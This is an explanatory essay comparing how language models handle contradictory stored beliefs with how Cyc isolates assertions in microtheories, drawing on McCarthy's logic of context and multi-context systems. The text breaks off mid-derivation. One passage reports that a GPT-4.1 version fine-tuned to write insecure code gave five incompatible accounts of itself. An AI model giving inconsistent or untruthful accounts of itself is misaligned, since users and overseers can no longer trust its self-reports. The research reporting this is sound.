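# Can contexts keep contradictions apart in a language model's stored beliefs, as microtheories do in Cyc?

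## Stored beliefs and why contradictions spread

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Most of what it can state about the world comes from a very large body of writing that contains contradictions. New encyclopedias contradict old ones, political opponents describe the same event differently, and novels describe worlds with different facts. Builders of earlier AI systems also had to deal with contradictions. Cyc, a knowledge base that its makers have written by hand since 1984, divides its assertions into contexts called microtheories. Each microtheory must be free of strict contradictions, but the whole collection need not be. Nobody sorted the training text of a language model in this way. Whether such a model keeps conflicting claims apart anyway, or could learn to, is an open question.

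A context here is a set of shared assumptions under which claims count as true or false, such as those of a particular year, a novel or a person's opinions. In reality, gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull between them to a quarter. A novel might describe a world where gravity weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts the pull to an eighth. A reader can remember both laws without contradiction as long as she remembers which one belongs to the novel. If she forgets that, she has two statements that cannot both be true.

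### What a model learns and what it reads

The lasting part of a model is its weights, often billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how a model processes the prompt, or input text, "New Orleans is in". The model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a long series of computations called layers. The intermediate results, called activations, exist only while the model processes that text. The model then gives a probability for every possible next word, high for "Louisiana" and very low for "aardvark". The program picks a likely word, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process.

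Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next word of a passage from the words before it, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on much less data. Developers use it, for example, to favour the kinds of answer that human raters prefer.

A claim learned in training therefore differs in kind from a claim read in the prompt. A model told about the novel's inverse-cube law in a prompt may correctly use it to calculate a fall, but its weights don't change, and the next conversation starts without the novel. If the developers had trained the model on the novel, the law could come up in any later conversation, even if nobody mentioned the novel.

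Conflicts can arise in either place or between them. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, distinguish three cases, a division that *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses. (Both works call the prompt "context", which is common in the field and has nothing to do with contexts such as a year or a novel.)

In a conflict between weights and prompt, a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned. Such documents have considerable influence on the model's answers. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) gave nine leading models human-written arguments on 107 contentious American issues and found that authoritative sources easily swayed the models' stances, even though 38.6 per cent of model-issue pairs had shown a stance at least 95 per cent one-sided when the prompt contained no arguments.

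Two passages in a prompt can contradict each other. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 such conflicts, including outdated reports and differences of perspective. The models still fell short in resolving them, and they tended to favour whichever evidence came earlier.

The remaining case is conflict within the weights, the kind that a counterpart to microtheories would have to manage. Neither claim appears in the text given to the model, so an observer can only infer the conflict from what the model does. Xu and colleagues trace it mainly to inconsistent training text. Randomness in choosing each next word makes it worse, as do techniques for editing single facts in a trained model, which may change the answer to one phrasing of a question but not to another.

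### What counts as a stored belief

As a working definition, a stored belief is a claim that a model's weights dispose it to assert and act on when the prompt doesn't supply it. This definition is about behaviour and leaves open whether models have minds. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a similar one and cites the philosopher Schwitzgebel, for whom a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text that agrees with P, when asked directly. The definition here also requires the model to act on the claim, because a model that recites the inverse-square law on request but calculates orbits with an inverse-cube law would pass Schwitzgebel's test.

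*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a quick argument that models have beliefs. Models can name the capital of France, so they know it, and knowledge is just belief that is true and well supported. The paper then raises a difficulty. Belief differs from other ways of representing something because its standard of correctness is truth, so a false belief is defective. Context therefore matters in the gravity example, where a model is mistaken if it represents the inverse-cube law as simply holding, but not if it represents the law as holding in the novel.

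Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for whether a model's internal state counts as a belief, which it can meet to varying degrees. *Accuracy* requires the state to match the facts on questions the model should get right. *Coherence* requires that a claim and its negation not both be marked as true, and that rewording a claim not change whether it is marked as true. *Use* requires the model to draw on the state when it produces text. If researchers change the state behind "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false, the model should start recommending a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain. *Uniformity* requires the state to take the same form across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this mostly a practical requirement, because without it nobody could measure beliefs in a new domain.

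Coherence alone is too weak to show what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many properties besides truth are coherent, including truth in some other possible world. The physics in one context, such as a carefully written novel, may be as consistent as real physics, so one has to look at what the model does to tell which it treats as real.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked each model in one conversation how probable a medical condition was and in a separate conversation what to do about the same patient. If the stated probability captured all the model's information about the diagnosis, also knowing its decision would not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. The decision did improve them, so the stated probabilities left out some information, but the improvement was small for the strongest models.

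### How well words and decisions predict each other

Smolin and Wilder reported a broader test in September 2026, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took 500 cases from each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose result was uncertain. Nine models answered 16 separate prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, one as a number, another as one of five ranges, and the third on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision.

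Twelve of those decisions came in matched sets. A model might read that it should screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent, that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test, or that a bet gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. These are the same decision for anyone who maximises expected value, because a bet that gains *r* points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning exceeds 1/(*r* + 1).

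Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision they supposed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*x*) means log(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and the constants α and β belong to the particular prompt. A higher degree of belief can thus only make a yes more likely. After fitting the constants on one set of cases they turned to fresh ones, estimated *z* from the three probability reports alone and predicted the thirteen decisions. They also ran the prediction backwards, from decisions to reports.

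For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were far less accurate for weak models. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Allowing a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, which counts against the idea that a model's statements and decisions depend on separate states. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

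The patient's age and the transcript of the game were in the prompt, so *z* measures a judgement that the model forms as it reads, using stored knowledge about kidneys or liars, and not a stored belief. No case tested two contexts against each other. The study does support an assumption that all work on stored beliefs has to make, which is that a capable model's statements are a fair guide to its choices.

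It also distinguishes a model from its instances, where an instance is the weights together with a particular text. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five different pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then drew five independent probability estimates from each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Reports made after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than reports made after the same piece. The weights seem to give all instances a common starting point, but each instance's text then moves it away from that point, so a single conversation is poor evidence of the beliefs stored in the weights.

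### The sceptical view

Some researchers reject this vocabulary. Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, argued that a bare language model does not really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Emily Bender and others doubt that a system trained only on text can connect words to what they stand for. Herrmann and Levinstein object that Shanahan infers how a system works from its training goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time, as a by-product. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likewise finds that the main arguments against mental states in models tend to assume their conclusions. But these replies show only that models could have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still refuse to use the word "belief".

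*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of twelve models on the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence may well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because to assert something is to present oneself as believing it. The models mostly recognised the oddity, and most also accepted the sentence more readily when the speaker was only reading it off a worksheet. However, they did not reach these judgements by thinking about the speaker. The situations in which a model would itself utter such a sentence did not match those it ascribed to someone else who uttered it, and its written reasoning tended to cite a known rule about the paradox. A model can evidently learn that assertion expresses belief as just another fact about sentences. This is a reason not to take a model's assertions alone, without matching conduct, as proof of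 a stored belief.

Whether we call a model's dispositions "beliefs" matters little to the question of contexts. If the same weights dispose a model to apply the inverse-square law to a real planet on one occasion and the inverse-cube law to the same planet on another, something has gone wrong either way.

### What a contradiction does to a logic and to a model

In classical logic one contradiction is enough to ruin everything. Let P be "gravity weakens with the square of distance", and let Q be any claim at all, say "Paris is in Portugal". A system that has stored the real law and the novel's law with no labels holds P and also not-P, since the cube law rules out the square law. Then:

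1. P is true, so "P or Q" is true, because an "or" needs only one true part.
2. Not-P is true, so the first part of "P or Q" is false.
3. The second part must therefore be true: Paris is in Portugal.

The same steps would prove that Paris is not in Portugal. Logicians call this explosion, and William of Soissons found the argument in the twelfth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) explains that explosion is a practical problem for a computer that gathers information from many sources and draws inferences with a theorem prover. The information will often contain contradictions, no general procedure can find them all, and a hidden one may produce spurious answers to queries. One remedy is a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. Cyc instead keeps the conflicting claims in different microtheories.

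People seldom infer arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction. The encyclopedia's example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. In the theory, electrons orbit without radiating energy, but Maxwell's equations, which are also part of the theory, require them to radiate. Physicists did not use this contradiction to infer arbitrary claims about electrons.

A language model does not explode either, because it produces likely continuations rather than applying rules of inference to a list of sentences. Storing two conflicting laws of gravity in its weights will not change where it says Paris is. A contradiction does more local harm, such as making an answer unstable.

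In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) deliberately trained four small models on contradictory biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each person's biography came in two versions that differed in one fact, such as the person's university, so nothing else in the text could show when each version applied. In GPT-2 XL, confidence in an answer grew layer by layer until layer 40, near the end, and then fell as the rival answer gained probability. A matching model trained on only one version of each biography ended with a confident answer. The other three models showed the same pattern.

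Large commercial models are more consistent. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 175 short, clear questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow material did much worse. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. Graham and colleagues did not establish the cause, but the fine-tuning may have added a new self-description without removing the old one.

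Graham and colleagues also warn that varying answers need not be contradictions, since a question may be ambiguous or the model indifferent. The warning applies fully to contexts. After a long discussion of the novel, "How does gravity weaken with distance?" has two reasonable readings. A model that sometimes answers "square" and sometimes "cube" may be unsure whether the user means the real world or the novel's, while having no doubt about the physics of either. Graham and colleagues chose their questions to exclude such cases and built their measure to flag only glaring faults, so the large models' good scores are little evidence of how well those models keep contexts apart.

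The other harm is a plan that rests on incompatible premises. Suppose a model plans a real space mission, sets the launch speed by the inverse-square law and, many steps later, sizes an engine by the inverse-cube law. At twice the reference distance, the engine will face double the pull it was sized for, even though each step follows correctly from its own premise. Everything the model writes also becomes part of the prompt for the next step, and the branching experiment suggests that earlier text can strongly steer later judgements. There is less direct evidence for this harm than for unstable answers, because Smolin and Wilder tested single decisions and left longer tasks to future work. A user can compare two answers to the same question, but a plan may use both laws without stating either, so the fault would be harder to notice.

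## How Cyc uses microtheories

Cyc consists of statements in a formal logical language and programs that draw conclusions from them. Douglas Lenat started the project at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and his company Cycorp has developed it since 1995. Cyc's writers concentrate on everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, such as the fact that you should carry a glass of water with the open end up. By 2023 they had spent about 2,000 person-years entering tens of millions of assertions.

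### One world becomes hundreds

For its first five years, Cyc kept all its assertions in a single world, where each had to be compatible with every other. In *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, Lenat (1998) recalls that fitting each new fact and rule into this "flat" world became steadily harder. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, his team divided the knowledge base into hundreds of contexts. R. V. Guha did most of the programming and wrote his 1991 doctoral thesis on the mechanism, which also revived interest in formal logics of context.

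Assertions in Cyc could seem to contradict each other because their writers left conditions unstated. One assertion was that people can see other people's noses. Lenat (1995) points out that this seems to contradict the assertion that you cannot see anything, which is true in total darkness. A writer could add "if there is enough light" and every other necessary condition to the first assertion, then do the same for thousands more, but it is far less work to record once that a whole group of assertions holds only when there is enough light. An unstated condition causes no problem until somebody describes a situation in which it fails, and this happened more often as Cyc covered more subjects.

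Cyc adopted microtheories gradually. Yuret (1997) reports in *Microtheories*, a critical review of the project, that the team first put all existing material into one default microtheory, and that most assertions were still there at the time of a 1990 progress report. By 1996 Cyc had more than 500 microtheories. Yuret thought it remarkable that the engineers had kept so many assertions consistent without microtheories.

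### Assumptions, content and inheritance

A microtheory has two parts. Its content is the set of assertions that hold in it, and its assumptions are the conditions that all those assertions take for granted. Many of Cyc's microtheories describe ordinary circumstances on Earth, so they assume that solid objects have weight and that people walk on a floor or on the ground. If a microtheory has assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and contains the rule "if P then Q", the rule in full is

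(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ and P) ⇒ Q.

Writers enter only the short form. The assumptions matter again in lifting, which means carrying a claim from one context into another under a stated rule. For example, the claim that a cup falls if someone lets go of it needs no further condition in a microtheory about kitchens. Lifting it into one that also covers orbiting spacecraft turns it into "if someone lets go of a cup, and solid objects have weight there, the cup falls". Similarly, when the assertion about noses is lifted into a context where it is dark, it gains the condition that there is light, so it no longer contradicts anything.

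Microtheories have names, and Cyc can contain assertions about them just as it contains assertions about people or countries. The expression (ist M P) means that P is true in microtheory M. According to Cycorp's glossary entry *Microtheory*, each assertion belongs to exactly one microtheory. Writers may still assert the same sentence separately in several.

The most common form of lifting is inheritance. The link (genlMt M N) lets Cyc infer in microtheory M anything that is true in microtheory N. The name is short for "generalisation", since N is the more general microtheory. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), a proposal for joining Cyc to language models, gives the example of a microtheory for Canadian professional hockey, which inherits from microtheories for Canadian sports, professional sports, hockey, the period after 1900 and the real world. Inheritance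 runs only one way, so the general hockey microtheory doesn't inherit statements from the one for Canadian professional hockey.

The links also chain together. If M inherits from N, and N from a still more general microtheory, M receives the content of both. Writing C(M) for what writers have put directly into M, the set of assertions visible from M by inheritance is

V(M) = C(M) ∪ C(N₁) ∪ C(N₂) ∪ …,

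where N₁, N₂ and so on are all the microtheories that one can reach from M by following genlMt links upwards. A user who asks a question always asks it in some microtheory, and this choice determines which assertions Cyc can use to answer.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate this with Star Wars. Cyc can name several Jedi when asked in the StarWars context, but answers that there are none when asked in the RealWorld context. Suppose that the StarWars microtheory contains "Yoda is a Jedi" and the RealWorld microtheory contains "there are no Jedi". To answer a question asked in StarWars, the programs search that microtheory and everything above it. As long as that doesn't include RealWorld, the search leaves out the denial, and no step of reasoning can combine the two statements. The same applies in reverse to a question asked in RealWorld.

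A fictional world still needs many facts about the real one. Lenat remarks that, vampires aside, 99.9 per cent of the objects, events and places in *Dracula* follow the rules of the real world. A cup dropped in Star Wars should also fall. But if StarWars inherited everything from RealWorld, it would also inherit the claim that Jedi don't exist. Editors can put what the two worlds share into a more general microtheory, from which both inherit, and keep the claim about Jedi only in RealWorld. For the novel in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, "dropped objects fall" could go in the shared microtheory, while each law of gravity would have to go in the microtheory for its own world. For each such decision, an editor has to know which claims the fiction changes.

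Some assertions hold in every Cyc microtheory, including those that describe fiction. According to Cycorp's *MELD features* (1998), a guide to the logical language that Cyc shared with a US defence research programme, every microtheory inherits from one called BaseKB. Cyc's contexts therefore share a common set of assertions and are not fully isolated from one another.

### Strict contradictions and ordinary disagreements

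According to Cycorp's *Frequently Asked Questions*, "we only need to maintain consistency within contexts". The company's example is Bart Simpson, who is a fourth-grade boy in the microtheory for *The Simpsons* and a cartoon character in the one for the real world, although Cyc also records that cartoon characters cannot be real persons. Newtonian and quantum physics also contradict each other, but both are useful to an engineer who works within one at a time.

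Keeping a context consistent is harder because nearly every rule has exceptions. Birds fly, for example, but penguins are birds that don't. Cyc therefore distinguishes monotonic assertions, which hold without exception and can't be overridden by later information, from default assertions, which hold unless a better argument defeats them.

The term "monotonic" comes from logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* explains that classical logic is monotonic because adding premises never removes a conclusion. Default reasoning is not monotonic. From "Tweety is a bird" we can conclude that Tweety flies, but we have to withdraw that conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

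Almost everything in Cyc is a default, meaning that it can have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus give the example that everyone has a mother who is an older person. Even this rule must have had an exception, they point out, or an infinite number of people would already have been born. They count the spelling of a word and the sum of two integers among the few things without exceptions.

*MELD features* gives the clearest account of the rule against contradictions. If Cyc holds a fact monotonically and its negation is then entered or derived in the same microtheory, the system may reject the negation or discard the original fact, but it should report an error to the user either way. If the original fact was only a default, the system should compare the arguments on each side without reporting an error. A monotonic assertion always overrides a default one. The rule therefore covers how Cyc should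 handle a contradiction once it is found, but does not guarantee that a microtheory contains none.

According to Cycorp, Cyc accepts a claim if there is at least one argument for it and, for each argument against it, there is a preferable argument for it. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, most residents of the city of Vitoria mainly speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Living in Vitoria is an argument that Fred speaks Basque at home. The arguments against are that he is a Spaniard and that very few people anywhere speak Basque. Cyc prefers specific arguments to general ones, and the argument from Vitoria is the most specific of the three, so Cyc concludes that Fred speaks Basque. Cyc can weigh all three arguments within a single microtheory. If the ban on contradictions also covered defaults, the facts about Spaniards and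 Vitoria, like those about birds and penguins, would need separate microtheories, and Cyc could not use them together to reach a conclusion about Fred.

Defaults also make inheritance more flexible, because a microtheory can inherit a general default and override it with a more specific claim. Lenat and Marcus imagine codes of ethics working this way, with contexts that inherit general principles and revise them. A microtheory cannot override an inherited assertion that is monotonic.

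Later versions of Cyc use the word "monotonic" more loosely. According to Cycorp's glossary entry on truth values, Cyc initially stores rules and simple facts as "monotonically true", which means only that they have no exceptions at present. When an editor adds an exception, the assertion becomes a default. A separate mark, willNeverHaveExceptions, keeps the strict sense, and Cycorp's *Default true* confirms that nobody can add an exception to an assertion with this mark. In the earlier language, statements about a thing's category were strict unless specified otherwise, and nearly all other statements were defaults. The ban on contradictions therefore covers a different part of Cyc depending on the version. New information can override an assertion that merely lacks exceptions without violating the ban.

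### How editors keep a microtheory consistent

When an editor enters an assertion, a software tool searches for existing assertions that appear to contradict it and shows them to the editor. Lenat and Marcus consider such a warning "usually a good thing", because it tends to reveal a condition that nobody had written down. If two assertions name different kings of Sweden, for example, the kings probably reigned at different times. The editor works out the years in which each claim was true and moves it to a microtheory for those years, which removes the contradiction without deleting either claim.

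The tool can flag only the conflicts that Cyc's programs derive, and no improvement to the programs could make the check complete. Cyc's language includes all of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every set of first-order sentences, whether a contradiction follows from them. A program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but if there is none, it may run forever. While it runs, the user can't tell whether the microtheory is consistent or has a contradiction the program hasn't found yet. Cyc's language goes beyond first-order logic, which makes the problem harder.

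In practice, Cyc doesn't attempt the exhaustive search. It once had a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any assertion in the language, but Cyc used it only when every faster method had failed. Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out. Cycorp switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

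Cyc now divides its reasoning among more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One stores every chain of locations in advance, so it can look up in one step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another solves sets of linear equations. Cyc also limits how long each reasoner may run. These measures make Cyc fast enough to hold a conversation, but a contradiction can remain in a microtheory for years if finding it takes a combination of steps that no reasoner covers. Editors maintain consistency by resolving conflicts as they come up, and nobody has proved that the knowledge base is consistent.

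Yuret asks why anyone should use microtheories when a program could record who entered each claim and return all the conflicting answers with their sources. That would be enough for looking up single facts, but Cyc has to combine claims into long arguments, and a list of sources doesn't show which claims may go into the same argument. *MELD features* gives this as a practical reason for microtheories. The programs look first at assertions in the same microtheory, because only these come with an assurance that they are true together. The checking is limited, so the assurance is weaker than it sounds, but it still narrows the search.

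### What went wrong with the first design

In 1998 Lenat judged the original mechanism inadequate. Lifting took so much computation that his team only ever allowed trivial special cases of it. That left little reason to write down a microtheory's assumptions, which matter mainly when a claim is moved out of the context where everyone takes them for granted. The work was also painstaking and had little short-term benefit, so hardly anyone did it. The lack of recorded assumptions in turn limited lifting, because a program can't add missing conditions to a lifted rule if nobody has written them down.

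Editors also found it hard to decide where an assertion belonged. For example, "people shake hands when they meet" could go under business, Western culture or the twentieth century. Queries raised the same difficulty, because the user's context also has to be identified. Yuret had complained a year earlier that published accounts of Cyc did not explain how the system would select a microtheory for a query. In the Star Wars example, the user names the context, so Cyc does not have to select one.

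Cyc could still miss conclusions when the premises were in different microtheories. Suppose that a hospital's microtheory contains "Ann is a surgeon" and a legal one contains "if Ann is a surgeon, she needs a licence". A user in a third microtheory asks whether Ann needs a licence. Cyc contains both assertions, but it cannot derive the answer unless both are visible from the third microtheory. Lenat compared this to a familiar problem in programming, where code in one package cannot use another package's definitions until someone imports them. An editor can fix the problem by creating a microtheory that inherits from both, but has to know that the two belong together, and a user who receives no answer is not told that a connection is missing.

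Yuret argued that dividing Cyc into microtheories risked reproducing a weakness Lenat had set out to avoid. Lenat wanted to build one large knowledge base because expert systems, programs that each cover a single narrow field, could not draw on one another's knowledge.

### Twelve dimensions

Lenat's solution was to analyze the assumptions themselves. He argued that contexts differ along about a dozen mostly independent dimensions, and that any region in the space formed by those dimensions is a context, even if no one has named it.

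Four of the dimensions are absolute time (such as 1998), type of time (such as weekends), absolute place and type of place. Others are the culture of the people involved, the topic, the granularity (how finely the claim describes things), and a combined dimension for sophistication and security. The epistemological dimension records whether somebody knows a claim, believes it, expects it, intends it or wishes it were true. It also distinguishes ways of saying something untrue, including lying, making an error, joking and simplifying. The remaining dimensions are argument preference, justification, and one for miscellaneous assumptions of a particular domain.

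Suppose, in a case like Ann's, that P holds throughout Canada from 1990 to 2000, and that "if P then Q" holds throughout North America from 1995 onwards. Then Q holds where the two overlap, in Canada from 1995 to 2000. A program can calculate this from the coordinates, so no editor has to foresee that anyone will combine the two claims. Placing a new assertion should also become easier, because the writer can consider one dimension at a time instead of choosing from thousands of names.

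The calculation works only if each claim holds everywhere in its region. "It rained in Texas in 1997" and "the streets of Texas were full of people in 1997" are each true of only some places on some days, so we can't conclude from them that it rained on anyone. Lenat wanted Cyc to record whether an assertion holds everywhere in a context or only somewhere in it. He conceded that reasoning over twelve dimensions would need a much larger set of rules than the old design, but he expected more efficient lifting to make up for this.

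Cyc kept its named microtheories, which Lenat and Marcus put at about 10,000 in 2023, with separate ones for places, times, cultures, activities and the beliefs of particular people or groups. One part of the 1998 plan is recognisable in functions such as IntersectContexts, which construct a context from others on demand and so keep the number of names down. Lost conclusions also remain a problem. When P is true in one context and "P implies Q" in another, Cyc's rules about contexts have to determine where Q should hold, and Lenat and Marcus still count this among the most important tasks for those rules.

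### Copeland's objection

In 1998, Lenat worried that conclusions were not reaching the contexts where users needed them. The philosopher Jack Copeland had the opposite worry, that conclusions would spread too far. His *CYC* (1997) examines what Cyc does when it contains a contradiction. It draws on publications from 1990 and 1991, when most assertions were still in a single microtheory. Its references include a 1992 guide to microtheories, but the paper never discusses microtheories.

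When the version of Cyc that Copeland describes detected a contradiction, it traced both conflicting conclusions back to their premises and tried to reject one, using editors' records of which premises were least reliable. If this failed, it ranked the two arguments by general criteria, one of which favoured the shorter argument. Copeland objects that favouring shorter arguments does not protect Cyc, because explosion, the derivation of any statement from a contradiction, takes very few steps. He derives "the world ended ten minutes ago" from A and not-A in two steps, or in three if the logic is restricted to Horn clauses, the simple kind of statement for which Cyc's general inference was complete.

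If both defences failed, Copeland saw three options. The system could shut down and wait for a person, set aside every assertion involved in the contradiction, or carry on regardless. Setting assertions aside may disable much of the knowledge base if one of them has served as a premise many times. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had recommended something like the third option in 1991. They compared Cyc's knowledge to a set of buttes, steep hills that stand separately, so that a tremor in one leaves the others standing. Copeland replied, "This looks like quicksand to me." Cyc was a single integrated system, and conclusions drawn in one butte were available in all the others, so he saw no reason to assume that the damage would stay local. Inside the affected area, the system would answer yes to any question, and he asked readers to imagine it in charge of missiles.

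Nobody from the Cyc project appears to have answered Copeland directly. Lenat's discussion of darkness and noses, published two years before Copeland's article, comes closest. It shows that many apparent contradictions disappear once editors separate the contexts, but Copeland was asking about the ones that remain.

The visibility rules in *MELD features* answer his argument better. A conclusion drawn in one microtheory is generally unavailable in others, whereas he assumes that a conclusion drawn in one part of Cyc is available in every other part. A contradiction about the Jedi in StarWars therefore can't affect the answer to a question asked in RealWorld. The lack of a general theorem prover probably helps too, though Cycorp switched it off for other reasons. Explosion requires a program to infer "P or Q" from P for an arbitrary Q, and a reasoner that looks up locations doesn't need that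 step. Even without explosion, Cyc could give a wrong answer by relying on the false half of a contradiction.

Copeland's worry still applies wherever one microtheory inherits from another, because everything in the more general microtheory, including any contradiction, is visible from the more specific one. If editors overlooked a strict contradiction in the microtheory for hockey, it would also be present in the one for Canadian professional hockey, and a contradiction in BaseKB would be present in every context in Cyc.

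## When a partition stops a contradiction from spreading

The BaseKB case shows that dividing a knowledge base into contexts does not isolate them if claims can pass freely between them. Symbolic notation for the contexts and the rules between them makes it easier to work out which arrangements stop a contradiction from spreading.

### Truth in a context

Cyc's expression (ist M P) belongs to a logic of context that Guha developed alongside John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. McCarthy, in *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), writes it as ist(c, p), with c for the context and p for the proposition. He gives these examples:

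ist(Sherlock Holmes stories, "Holmes is a detective")

ist(US legal history, "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice")

Holmes has no wife in the stories and one in legal history. His mother's maiden name is Jackson in legal history but undefined in the stories, so a context can leave a question open. These statements don't contradict each other, because each is about what holds in a particular context.

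Given ist(c, p), a program may enter context c, write p by itself, and derive q by ordinary logic. When it leaves c, it records ist(c, q) rather than q by itself. For example, a program that enters the novel where the inverse-cube law holds can calculate that doubling the distance cuts the pull to an eighth, but after leaving it may conclude only that this is true in the novel.

The conditional "if the assumptions of c hold, then p" is weaker than ist(c, p), though McCarthy calls the two analogous. Suppose that Ann is in her office in the context of 5 p.m. and not in her office in the context of 6 p.m. We can infer that she left in between. If we instead had the conditionals "if it is 5 p.m., Ann is in her office" and "if it is 6 p.m., she is not", we could infer only that it isn't both 5 p.m. and 6 p.m.

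Lifting rules connect the contexts. If context c₁ makes all the assumptions of c₂ and perhaps some more, c₁ specialises c₂, and one of McCarthy's rules for inheritance has the form

specialises(c₁, c₂) ∧ ist(c₂, p) ∧ ¬ab(p, c₁, c₂) → ist(c₁, p).

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and "ab" stands for "abnormal". The rule carries p into the more specific context unless p is an exception there. McCarthy thought it more useful to have rules that change a sentence as they carry it between contexts. One of his contexts describes toy blocks without mentioning time, and contains the rule that a block on another block is above it. To use that rule when blocks can move, a program starts from "A is on B in situation S₀" and enters the context for that situation, where the sentence becomes "A is on B". It infers that A is above B, leaves the context, and records "A is above B in situation S₀".

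### Contexts with their own logics

McCarthy's contexts share one formal language. Fausto Giunchiglia and his colleagues developed multi-context systems, in which each context can have its own language and its own methods of inference. *What is Local Models Semantics?* (Ghidini and Giunchiglia, 2002) bases the approach on the principles that reasoning is local, since it uses only part of what is available, and that the reasoning in different contexts must be compatible.

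Their example is a box with six sectors that contains exactly two balls. Mr Blue looks at it from one side and sees two columns, left and right. Mr Pink looks from another side and sees three: left, centre and right. Neither can judge depth, so two balls in line look like one. "There is a ball on the right" may be true for Mr Blue and false for Mr Pink. "There is a ball in the centre" has no meaning in Mr Blue's view, because it has no centre column.

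The views still constrain each other. If Mr Blue sees only one ball, the balls are in line from his side, so Mr Pink must see two. Likewise, if Mr Pink sees only one, Mr Blue must see two. These constraints leave 12 possible pairs of views. If Mr Blue sees a ball only on the left, three pairs remain, in which Mr Pink sees balls at left and centre, left and right, or centre and right. If Mr Pink sees nothing in the centre, he must then see balls on the left and right. This conclusion depends on a fact from Mr Blue's view, but reaching it doesn't require copying Mr Blue's sentence into Mr Pink's context, where "left" means something else.

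No one needs a complete description of the box, either. Different arrangements of the balls can give the same two views, so even a person who knew both views could not always tell which arrangement was real.

Brewka and Eiter (2007), in *Equilibria in Heterogeneous Nonmonotonic Multi-Context Systems*, extended the framework to combine contexts that use default reasoning with contexts that use classical logic. Bridge rules carry information between them. A typical rule is

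(c₁ : p) ← (c₂ : q), not (c₃ : r),

which adds p to context c₁ if c₂ contains q and c₃ does not contain r. An equilibrium is a choice of beliefs for every context that remains stable once all the bridge rules have been applied: each context accepts exactly what follows, by its own logic, from its own content and whatever the rules add to it.

Even when every context is consistent, the system as a whole may have no equilibrium, or stable state. For example, a system might have one context for each of two shops. One bridge rule adds "shop A cuts its prices" to A's context unless B's context contains "shop B cuts its prices". Another adds "shop B cuts its prices" to B's context if A's context contains "shop A cuts its prices". If A cuts its prices, B does too, and then the first rule no longer supports A's cut. If A doesn't, B doesn't either, and then the first rule adds A's cut. Neither context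 contains a contradiction, so checking each one separately would not reveal the problem. Brewka, Ellmauthaler and colleagues, in *Inconsistency Management in Reactive Multi-context Systems*, treat the same kind of failure as global inconsistency in systems that receive a continuous stream of new information.

### The novel in symbols

The gravity example needs three contexts: R for the real world, N for the novel, and P for the physics that R and N both inherit. Let S be the inverse-square law, K the inverse-cube law, and F the claim that dropped objects fall. Every context also contains ordinary mathematics, which implies that S and K cannot both be true if there is any gravitational pull.

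Suppose first that an editor puts S into P as a monotonic assertion, and that N inherits all of P without exceptions:

1. ist(P, S), because S is part of the shared physics.
2. ist(P, p) → ist(N, p) for every p, because N inherits everything in P.
3. ist(N, K), because the novel describes an inverse-cube law.
4. Therefore ist(N, S), from 1 and 2.
5. Also ist(N, ¬S), from 3 and mathematics.

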